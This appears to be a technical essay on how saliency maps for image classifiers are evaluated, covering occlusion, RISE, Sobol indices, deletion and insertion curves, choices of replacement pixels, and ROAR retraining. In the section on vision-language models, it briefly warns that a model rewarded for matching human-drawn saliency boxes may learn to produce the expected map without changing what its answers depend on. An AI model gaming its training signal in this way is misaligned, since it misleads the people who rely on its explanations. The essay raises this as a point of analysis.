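In the network whose effects add up, the falls of 6 and 4 correctly divide the output of 10 between the two regions. In the network for which either region is enough, the regions could be, for example, two boats in a harbour. Covering one boat changes nothing because the other is still visible, so the occlusion map is blank even though the output depends entirely on the boats. A fall of zero therefore shows only that the region made no difference while everything else was visible. The third network needs both regions, such as a mast and a hull. Covering either one removes the whole output, so each appears decisive, and the falls add up to 20, twice the output.

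*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single combination, the one in which all the other regions are present. The full Shapley value, averaged over every order, is 5 for A and 5 for B, whether either region suffices or both are needed. Occlusion gives each region 0 if either suffices and 10 if both are needed. The paper says that the estimate is unbiased if the features inside the patch are independent of those outside, but statistical independence is not enough. The network has to add up the regions' effects. If it needs only one of two boats in a photograph, covering either one while the other is visible doesn't lower the score, even if boats like these appear in photographs independently of each other.

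Covering A and B together, as well as separately, shows how they combine:

$$f(\text{A and B})-f(\text{A only})-f(\text{B only})+f(\text{neither})$$

This is 0 when the effects add up, −10 when either region suffices and +10 when both are needed. But an image divided into 49 regions has 1,176 pairs of regions and about 563 trillion combinations of visible and hidden regions, so any practical method has to use a sample of the combinations.

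### Random masks

RISE samples its masks at random. For each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is equally likely to be 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden). They enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which softens most edges and leaves many pixels dimmed instead of fully hidden. They then cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction. They multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and run the network on the result. There are far fewer coarse masks to sample from than masks that switch each pixel on or off separately, and coarse masks avoid the fine speckle that can itself cause large swings in the output.

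The score of pixel λ is the average of the masks' values at that pixel, weighted by the network's output:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

*N* is the number of masks, $I\odot M_i$ is the image multiplied by mask *i*, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask, here 0.5. For masks of zeros and ones, the formula estimates the average output when the pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. On their deletion and insertion curves, RISE did better than Grad-CAM and the sliding patch. They also used RISE to explain why ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones.

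The random masks used by RISE correct the blank map in the harbour example. We can add a third region, C, that has no effect on the output. If a mask shows each region half the time, then in the network for which either A or B suffices, the average output is 10 when A is visible and 7.5 when C is visible. In the network that needs both, the averages are 5 and 2.5. B scores the same as A, so both score 2.5 higher than C in each network. The RISE map therefore shows which regions matter, but not whether the network needs one or both of them. C also scores well above zero despite having no effect, so only the differences between scores within a RISE map are informative.

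RISE's use of random masks introduces sampling error. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, compared RISE maps made with 10,000 masks to maps of the same images made with fewer. On 500 ImageNet images, the rank correlation was 0.65 with 1,000 masks and only 0.73 with 7,000. Two RISE maps of the same image can therefore rank its regions differently by chance. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes.

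Fel and colleagues proposed a method that varies the masks, measures how much the output varies in response, and gives each region two numbers. A region's first-order Sobol index is the share of this variation that the region explains by itself, and its total index adds the share explained by its interactions with other regions. With a grid of 11 × 11 regions, the method took 3,936 forward passes. If masks show A and B half the time, as before, each has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, whether either one is enough or both are needed. The gap between the two indices shows that the regions interact, but not how. In one of the paper's examples, the tufted tips of a cat's ears mattered to ResNet-50 only when an eye was also visible.

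### Grad-CAM compared with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness against occlusion maps. For 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, they measured the rank correlation between each method's saliency map and the occlusion map. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the places in the image in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM averaged 0.254 and CAM 0.208. Guided backpropagation, a version of input gradients that passes back only positive values, averaged 0.168. Multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation gave 0.261. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than the existing methods.

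These correlations are low. If the scores in both maps followed bell curves, Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 would mean that the two maps agreed on which of two random places mattered more about 59% of the time, compared with 57% for CAM, 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for guessing. The result supports the claim that Grad-CAM carries some information about which regions matter to the network's output, but it doesn't support using a Grad-CAM map as a quick substitute for an occlusion map.

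Some of that information may have nothing to do with the network. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and Fel and colleagues report that pointing at the centre of the image hits the named object 69.6% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007. A bright spot in the centre of every map would probably correlate with occlusion too. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM only with other saliency methods, so we don't know how much of the 0.254 correlation such a spot would have achieved.

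The comparison with CAM also cannot show whether gradients make better weights, because Grad-CAM before its ReLU gives the same map as CAM on every network that CAM works on. The gap between 0.254 and 0.208 must therefore come from the ReLU or from differences between the networks.

A low correlation between Grad-CAM and an occlusion map can also arise without any fault in Grad-CAM. The ReLU sets every cell that doesn't support the class to zero, but the occlusion map can still give those places different values, so the rankings differ over what may be most of the background. Grad-CAM also scores individual cells of the last convolutional layer's grid, whereas covering one patch of pixels changes many of those cells at once.

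### Should occlusion be the standard?

Occlusion has an advantage over gradients because it measures how much the output actually falls when the network processes an altered image. But it shows only the effect of replacing one patch alone with a particular colour. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, examined how much the result depends on the way the image is covered. They divided ImageNet images into 16 patches, replaced one patch at a time, and correlated the falls in the class score with the total saliency in each patch. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342, ahead of a version of integrated gradients at 0.261 and RISE at 0.192.

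They then trained the network further on a mixture of complete images and images with one patch missing, to make it familiar with covered images. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.236, below the 0.255 for the same version of integrated gradients, and RISE's fell to 0.131. Nearly a third of Grad-CAM's correlation had depended on how the network reacted to a kind of image missing from its earlier training. The number of patches also affected the scores. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, although their order stayed much the same. Correlation with occlusion is therefore useful for comparing methods under one set-up, but the size of the correlation means little by itself.

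BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, scored 0.797 on the test with its own built-in map. The effects of separate regions in such a network come close to adding up, so covering one patch at a time is nearly the right way to measure them. A low score on ResNet-50 could mean that the saliency map is unfaithful or that the network uses regions in combination, and the test doesn't show which. Hesse and colleagues accept that their test treats regions as if they acted independently. They argue that every explanation has to be simpler than the network, and that no particular degree of simplicity is the correct one. That is a fair defence of using the test to rank methods, but it also means that a high score shows agreement with one simplification of the network.

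Occlusion maps can also fail tests. When Fel and colleagues removed pixels from images in order of their occlusion scores, the output of a ResNet-50 fell more slowly than when they removed pixels at random. In a similar test by Petsiuk and colleagues, however, a sliding patch did almost as well as Grad-CAM. Ignoring combinations of regions could make an occlusion map uninformative, but would not normally make it worse than random, so the settings or the software probably contributed to Fel and colleagues' result. Because results vary this much, studies that use occlusion as a reference need to state the patch size, stride and covering colour.

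Recent work on transformers has not settled what occlusion shows about importance. Hesse and colleagues found lower correlations on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 saliency methods, including occlusion, on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. They hid random sets of 224 pixels and checked whether the output fell most when the hidden pixels had high saliency. Occlusion's average correlations ranged from −0.024 to 0.050, and no method averaged above 0.085 on any network. Results varied far more between single images than between the methods' averages, so the test could not separate good maps from bad ones. They advise against judging saliency methods by a single correlation of this kind.

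*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses occlusion to measure what caused the output of MedGemma, a family of models that take medical images and text as input. On PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays, maps of the models' attention weights had rank correlations of −0.05 to −0.17 with the occlusion maps. For integrated gradients and two methods that build on attention, the correlations were −0.18 to −0.28. These methods tended to give higher scores to patches that changed the output less when covered. Noise in the occlusion maps would pull the correlations towards zero, so it can't explain consistently negative ones. On a second dataset, however, the correlations for attention were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06.

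RISE, which also works by covering parts of the image, had a correlation of only about 0.01 with the occlusion maps on PadChest. The paper attributes this to the models barely responding to random masking, which makes occlusion a doubtful reference here too. If hiding random parts of an X-ray hardly changes a model's answer, the model may be finding the same evidence in many places, as in the harbour example, or it may be making little use of the image. Covering one patch at a time can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

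## How are deletion and insertion curves computed and read?

A deletion test removes regions of an image cumulatively, starting with the one the saliency map ranks highest, and records the network's output after each removal. In the harbour example, removing the first boat changes nothing, but removing the second as well lowers the output. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions, most salient first, recording the output after each step.

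### Region perturbation

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test on black-and-white pixels to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. They ranked non-overlapping squares of 9 × 9 pixels by saliency and replaced the squares one after another with random pixel values. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, since the order of the irrelevant regions was of little interest to them. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall in the output:

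$$\text{AOPC}=\Big\langle\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, *L* is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A high AOPC is good because it means the output fell early.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map with a random order on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three, followed by deconvolution, which runs the network's filters in reverse, and then input gradients. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, input gradients did worse than the random order. They did better with the same network on MIT Places, which it was trained on, so the researchers suspected that gradients become unreliable on images unlike the training data. All the methods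 had a smaller lead over the random order on the two scene collections than on ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere, so the order of the squares matters less.

### The algorithms for deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues continued the removal to the last pixel and added the insertion test. Their deletion algorithm has five steps:

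1. Rank all the pixels by saliency.
2. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of the class it predicts.
3. Set the next *N* pixels in the ranking to black, run the network again and record the probability of the same class.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is black.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

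The insertion algorithm uses the same ranking but starts from a blurred copy of the image. Each step restores the next *N* pixels to their original values, until the image is complete. A good saliency map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. The published pseudocode for insertion takes its first value from the original image, which must be a mistake, because the curve starts with the blurred image. With 224 steps, this mistake changes the area by at most about 0.002.

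A standard way to calculate the area is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For *n* equal steps and recorded outputs $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n$, it gives

$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{h_0}{2}+h_1+\cdots+h_{n-1}+\frac{h_n}{2}\Big)$$

Suppose an image has only four regions, and two saliency maps rank them in opposite orders.

| Fraction removed | Output, order A, B, C, D | Output, order D, C, B, A |
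|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Area** | **0.2875** | **0.6** |

For the first map, the area is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.2875. The second map ranks the most influential region last, so the output stays high for most of the test and the area is 0.6. The AOPC over the same steps is 0.58 for the first map and 0.33 for the second.

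If both tests use the same replacement value, these numbers also give the insertion curves. Restoring A to an empty image gives the network the same input as removing D, C and B from the full image. The first map's insertion curve is therefore 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.85, 0.9, which is the second map's deletion curve in reverse, and its area is also 0.6. For any map, the insertion area equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking. A random order therefore has the same average area in both tests, because a reversed random ranking is still random. Petsiuk and colleagues used black in deletion and a blur in insertion, so neither equality holds for their results.

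The two tests together still cover only part of the network's behavior. Four regions can be visible or hidden in 16 combinations. The deletion curve for the first map covers five of them, and the insertion curve adds three more.

### Why areas differ between networks

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues reported these average areas on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
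|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding patch | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |

RISE, the method the paper introduces, did best in every column. It may have had some advantage in the deletion test, because it builds its maps by darkening parts of the image and the test also blackens pixels. Grad-CAM and LIME were close, and both did better than the sliding patch.

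Insertion values were better for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, but in deletion all four methods did better on VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues described the values as better for ResNet-50 without limiting this to insertion, and found it natural because ResNet-50 classifies images more accurately.

The area depends on the network's confidence as well as on the map. Suppose a second network's output for every version of the four-region image is two-thirds of the first network's, so that it starts at 0.6 instead of 0.9. The first map ranks the regions equally well for both networks, but its deletion area falls from 0.2875 to 0.19, which looks like an improvement, and its insertion area falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which looks like a deterioration. VGG-16's results show this pattern, with smaller areas than ResNet-50 in both tests. Either lower confidence or a greater sensitivity to missing pixels, regardless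 of which pixels are missing, would produce it.

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, found the same pattern when they replaced pixels with blurred ones in both tests. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.18 on VGG-16 and 0.31 on ResNet-50, and its insertion area was 0.58 on VGG-16 and 0.65 on ResNet-50. Their deletion area for ResNet-50 is two and a half times what Petsiuk and colleagues measured for the same method and architecture. So areas from different papers aren't comparable either, unless the papers used the same trained network, images and replacement values.

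Samek and colleagues found that the AOPC rose with accuracy as they trained a network on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. They suggested that map quality could help judge networks, at least those that share an architecture. But the network's growing confidence may explain part of the rise, because the AOPC can't exceed the output for the original image, and training usually raises that output.

Normalising removes the differences in starting and finishing values. The tester also runs the network on the blank image and rescales each output:

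$$\tilde h_i=\frac{h_i-h_{\text{blank}}}{h_{\text{full}}-h_{\text{blank}}}$$

The full image now counts as 1 and the blank one as 0. In the example with two networks, both deletion areas become 0.32. It is best to rescale each image's curve before averaging, because otherwise the images with the most confident predictions dominate. But if the network's outputs for the full and blank images are almost the same, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies noise.

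Normalising doesn't correct for a network's sensitivity to missing pixels. If the output collapses whenever 5% of the image is missing, every map gets a small area under its deletion curve, including a random one. To detect this, the tester has to delete pixels in random order on the same network and images.

### What the area leaves out

The curve depends only on the order of the saliency scores. A map that scores four regions 100, 2, 1 and 0 gets the same area as one that scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first attributes nearly everything to one region. A good area therefore supports the map's ranking, but not the strength of its colours. Tied scores are a further problem for Grad-CAM, because its ReLU often leaves many pixels at zero and the software has to order them arbitrarily, for example row by row from the top. This usually affects only the end of the curve, where the output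 has levelled off, but if the coloured area is small, most of the curve depends on that arbitrary order.

The area also doesn't show the curve's shape. A curve with outputs of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has an area of 0.2875, the same as the first map's curve in the four-region example. In that example, removing any region changes the output, whereas here the first removal causes the whole fall, and the network still gives the class a probability of 0.2 when the image is blank. Plotting the curve shows this, as well as any place where the output rises during deletion. A rise can mean that the removed pixels were evidence against the class, or that the network responded to the edge of the hole as if it were a new object.

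#### Probability or class score

Petsiuk and colleagues plotted the probability after softmax. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) also plots it, although the paper defines the maps it compares as explanations of the class score before softmax. Plotting the score instead of the probability can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose the only other class always has a score of 2, and two maps give different orders for removing four regions.

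| Regions removed | Class score, map 1 | Class score, map 2 | Probability, map 1 | Probability, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Area** | **4.75** | **5.00** | **0.82** | **0.64** |

Map 1 is slightly better by class score, because deleting its first region lowers the score by 7. Map 2 is clearly better by probability, because the probability hardly changes until the score comes close to the rival's. Grad-CAM explains the class score, so a curve of class scores tests it more directly, though the curve needs normalising because class scores have no fixed range. A curve of probabilities is more relevant to finding out what would change the network's answer.

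#### Step size

Larger steps save time but make maps harder to tell apart. If the tester removes two regions at a time in the four-region example, the first map's outputs are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and the area under its curve rises from 0.2875 to 0.325. The second map's area falls from 0.6 to 0.575, so the gap between the maps shrinks from 0.3125 to 0.25. The areas change because the straight lines of the trapezoid rule cut across the steep parts of both curves.

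Englebert and colleagues removed 224 pixels at a time from images of 224 × 224 pixels, which takes 224 steps. Computing both curves for one method on their 2,000 images therefore takes about 900,000 forward passes. These steps are fine enough for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, where each cell of the last grid covers 1,024 pixels, because the order of pixels within a cell depends mostly on the interpolation that enlarged the map and little on the network.

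### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Novello and colleagues hid random patches of an image and scored each patch by the statistical dependence between its visibility and the network's output. On ResNet-50, their method had a better deletion area than RISE (0.105 against 0.114) but a worse insertion area (0.481 against 0.554). They noticed their maps were sharper than RISE's and proposed that deletion favours sharp maps while insertion favours spread-out ones.

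This is because the two tests start from different images. A deletion test starts with a complete image, and removing a few critical pixels can lower the output so much that the order in which the rest are removed hardly matters. An insertion test starts with almost nothing, and a few critical pixels may not be enough for the network to recognise an object. A broader map also restores the surroundings, which helps raise the output.

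To check this, Novello and colleagues varied the number of patches in their own method on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. Moving from a 6 × 6 grid to a 10 × 10 grid, which makes the map sharper, improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340. A finer grid also makes the estimate of each patch's score noisier for a given number of masks, which may account for some of the loss in insertion but would not explain why deletion improved.

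Methods that use pixel gradients are a more extreme case. In the same comparison on EfficientNet, integrated gradients had the best deletion area of any method, 0.078, compared with 0.113 for RISE. But its insertion area was only 0.248, compared with 0.439 for RISE. Englebert and colleagues also found that integrated gradients did well in deletion and very poorly in insertion. They regard the good deletion result as trivial, because gradients pick out pixels whose alteration strongly affects the output. Destroying those pixels can confuse a network even if they are not enough to support its answer. A low deletion area alone is therefore weak evidence that a map has found the object or pattern that the network recognised.

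Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because, they argue, it stays close to the original image, while insertion starts from a black one. But they used black in both tests, so both curves run between the original image and a black one. Their argument is a good reason to concentrate on the first part of a deletion curve, as Samek and colleagues did, but a weaker reason to trust the area under the whole curve.

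### Comparing a map with a random order

The area under a deletion or insertion curve means little unless it is compared with the area for a random ranking. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) runs deletion and insertion tests on a small convolutional network trained to recognise diseases in photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants, which it does with 99.52% accuracy. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) applies almost the same tests to a network that recognises hand signs. Both studies compare Grad-CAM with a random ranking and with Grad-CAM++, which produced sharper maps.

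| Study and ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant disease, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Plant disease, Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Plant disease, random order | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM's insertion area for plant diseases is 0.932, but restoring the pixels in random order gives 0.902. The random score is probably this high because the network can recognise many of the blurred images from which the test starts. When Mandal and colleagues blurred the test images at five strengths in a separate experiment, accuracy stayed above 90% at all but the strongest. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.030 is less than a third of the gap between the random score and a perfect score of 1. The researchers measured the random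 order on only 50 images and the maps on 200, so a difference this small could partly come from the choice of images.

In the deletion test, both plant-disease maps did worse than the random order. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that the network can still detect the disease elsewhere after the compact area marked by Grad-CAM is removed. This is plausible, but the pattern of removed pixels may matter too. A random order scatters missing pixels over the whole leaf and breaks up its texture, much as noise would, and the strongest noise in their other experiment reduced accuracy to about 20%. A control that removed random blocks as large as Grad-CAM's highlights would help separate the two explanations.

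If the deletion and insertion tests had used the same replacement value, their average areas for a random order would have been equal. For plant diseases they were 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion, too large a gap to be chance. The deletion test must therefore have replaced pixels with something more disruptive than the blur, probably a constant colour, so the two columns measure the network's reaction to different kinds of damage.

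Mandal and colleagues give more weight to insertion and conclude that the highlighted regions are sufficient to support the network's decisions. The deletion result deserves equal weight, because a map can mark enough of a leaf to support a diagnosis without marking the parts whose removal would most reduce the network's confidence in it.

For hand signs, the maps were clearly better than the random order in both tests. The evidence is in the hand, which often fills only a small part of the photograph, so the order of the pixels matters a lot. But the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps did worse than Grad-CAM in both tests, whereas the work of Novello and colleagues suggests that sharper maps should do better in deletion. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute this to Grad-CAM++ highlighting only the fingers when the network used the whole hand. On the leaves, Grad-CAM++ did slightly better in deletion and slightly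 worse in insertion, as expected. Sharpness seems to help in deletion only when the network can't do without the small highlighted region.

Ahmed and Syfullah take their results as confirmation that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The curves support the claim that the hand matters more than the background. They are weaker evidence that Grad-CAM derived this from the network, because a hand outline drawn by a person would probably also beat a random order. A fixed bright spot in the centre of every image would be a stricter control than a random order.

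When both tests use the same replacement value, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives a score that can be compared with chance. Englebert and colleagues computed this score for Grad-CAM and got 0.40 on VGG-16 and 0.35 on ResNet-50. They did not run a random order, but on average its two areas would be equal and its score would be zero, so Grad-CAM was well above chance on both networks.

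In the results of Novello and colleagues, the same subtraction shows that a method can pass the test on one network and fail it on another. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of an image, had an insertion area of 0.222 and a deletion area of 0.224 on EfficientNet, so its ranking was no better than the same ranking reversed. On ResNet-50, it had the second-best insertion area of all the methods, 0.527, and a deletion area of 0.134.

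### Curves for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in words, so it has no single class score to plot. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average log-likelihood of the words in the model's original answer, which measures how probable that answer remains when the image changes. The score is normalised so that the original image counts as 100 and a blank one as 0. The paper reports scores after removing or restoring 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, rather than the area under the curve.

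Normalising is especially important here because the model can predict part of its answer from text alone. If a caption begins "a man riding a", "horse" is fairly probable even without an image. Subtracting the value for a blank image removes the text's contribution, so the curve measures only what the image adds.

Gong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on 1,000 images from each of three collections. Their saliency map adds up what each image patch contributes directly to an answer through the attention layers. On COCO Caption, a collection of everyday photographs, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the normalised value to 71.0 with their map, 76.4 with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and 86.2 with Grad-CAM. When they restored 30% of the pixels, the value reached 45.2 with their map, 45.7 with relevance propagation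 and 28.0 with Grad-CAM. Their map was better than relevance propagation at finding the few pixels whose removal lowered the value most, but the two were about equally good at finding pixels that could support the answer.

On COCO Caption, the insertion values at 5% were all close to zero, so they could not separate the methods. On the OpenPSG collection, they were all negative, ranging from −2.7 to −11.8, which means that showing the model a few patches on a blank canvas made its original answer less likely than showing it the canvas alone. The area under the whole curve would hide this effect.

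The comparison has no random-order baseline, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM's 86.2 is better than chance. CAM and Grad-CAM also have identical values in every column, which suggests that they produced the same maps and should count as one method.

Gong and colleagues then used their map in training, rewarding the model when its saliency fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant parts of the image. On a larger version of the model, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 19% to 30%. The curves for Qwen2.5-VL-3B describe the model before this training. A model rewarded for producing a certain map may learn to produce it without changing what its answers depend on, so the trained model needs its own deletion and insertion curves.

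## What should replace the pixels that are removed?

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so a deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes. If the output then falls, the network may have lost evidence or may have reacted to the replacement. The network learned from complete photographs, so a photograph dotted with grey or black squares is out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), and the output for it may mean little.

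Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs classified 76.68% of the originals correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged versions. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it. Only about 13 of the 76 percentage points it lost need be due to missing information.

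When parts of an image are blacked out, a classifier's wrong labels often fit the pattern of missing pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images with half the squares blacked out at random, the model's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this missingness bias.

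The bias can distort comparisons between saliency maps because it depends on the pattern of the holes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that removing pixels also isolates the ones that are left, and that both this isolation and the lost information lower the output. A map that scatters its top pixels over the image can therefore beat a compact Grad-CAM blob in a deletion test because removing those pixels damages the image more, as may have happened with the random order on the plant leaves.

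### Black, grey, blur, noise and inpainting

Testers have tried many replacement values, and each either leaves some of the old evidence in place or adds something new.

| Replacement value | Old evidence that may remain | New evidence it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | The outline of the removed region | Sharp edges and dark shapes |
| Mean colour of the dataset | The outline of the removed region | Grey surfaces |
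| Mean colour of the removed region | Its colour, and nearly everything if the region is small | Flat patches |
| Random noise | The outline of the removed region | A grainy texture |
| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours | A photograph that looks out of focus |
| Inpainting (a plausible invented background) | Whatever the surroundings imply | Objects or patterns that were never there |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that pixels filled with the dataset's mean colour, which is usually grey for natural photographs, can still contribute to a decision. A grey patch is poor evidence for a strawberry, for example, but may be good evidence for an elephant. Jain and colleagues also tried the dataset mean, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the ResNet's behaviour closely matched what they had found with black.

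LIME fills each region with that region's own mean colour, according to *REVEX* (2024), a paper on explaining video classifiers. This avoids colours foreign to the image, but *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight colourings and found that a region's own mean hid less information from the network than any single fixed colour. This weakness grew as the image was cut into more regions, because a small region is nearly uniform and its mean is close to the original pixels.

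Blur has a similar weakness. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced missingness bias on ResNets without removing it, but they could still roughly make out what was in completely blurred images. *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, describes a compromise that replaces each removed pixel with an intensity drawn at random from the same image. According to the paper, this is more realistic than black or blur but still liable to leave artefacts, and it proposes inpainting instead.

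#### What "zero" means

A program that sets pixels to zero may be painting them black or grey. Most classifiers receive normalised images, in which the software has subtracted the dataset's mean *m* from each colour channel and divided by its standard deviation *s*:

$$z=\frac{x-m}{s}$$

ImageNet images are often normalised using a red-channel mean of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black in the raw image (*x* = 0) then has a normalised value of *z* = −2.12, while *z* = 0 corresponds to *x* = 0.485, a medium level of red. Setting all three channels to zero after normalisation therefore gives a pixel the mean colour, a slightly warm grey, whereas doing so before normalisation makes it black, which is a different test. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the replacement in their deletion test both as a constant and as a constant grey level, so anyone repeating the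 test has to find out whether it was actually black. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) specifies its replacements more clearly. It deletes pixels by inserting the channel mean of the normalised input, and in a further test it fills them from their neighbours before normalisation.

#### Why RISE uses two replacement values

Replacement pixels can add spurious evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues write that if an insertion test restores an oval region to a plain canvas, the network may classify the picture as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph, which has little fine detail and doesn't surround the restored regions with sharp edges. They report that this gave higher scores for all methods.

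They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. They wanted deletion to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, so they used a constant. This is a good reason to think blur removes too little, but speed is a poor goal for a test of faithfulness because a fall caused by strange shapes counts as much as one caused by lost evidence. The same objection applies to current work. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report deletion and insertion results for their 2026 method but concede that such tests use inputs the model never encountered in training.

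### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set. The tester then measures the new network's accuracy on the altered test set. Low accuracy is evidence in favour of the saliency method, because it means the removed pixels held information that the network could not get from the remaining pixels.

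They applied this to 18 variants of gradient-based methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, with five networks for each altered dataset. They also tested a random order and a Sobel filter, which marks edges and knows nothing about the network. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Ranking | 50% of pixels removed | 90% of pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 69.1% | 63.5% |
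| Edge filter | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Input gradients | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (input gradients) | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad (input gradients) | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random order, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better on all three datasets at 10% removal. Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, did far better, and the researchers noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. But when they kept the top tenth of the pixels instead of removing them, SmoothGrad-Squared did no better on ImageNet than a random tenth (63.3% against 63.6%).

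The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one the saliency maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, however, the pixels may still have been informative to the original network. When two regions carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, the retrained network can use the other, so removing the first doesn't reduce accuracy and a faithful map gets a lower score.

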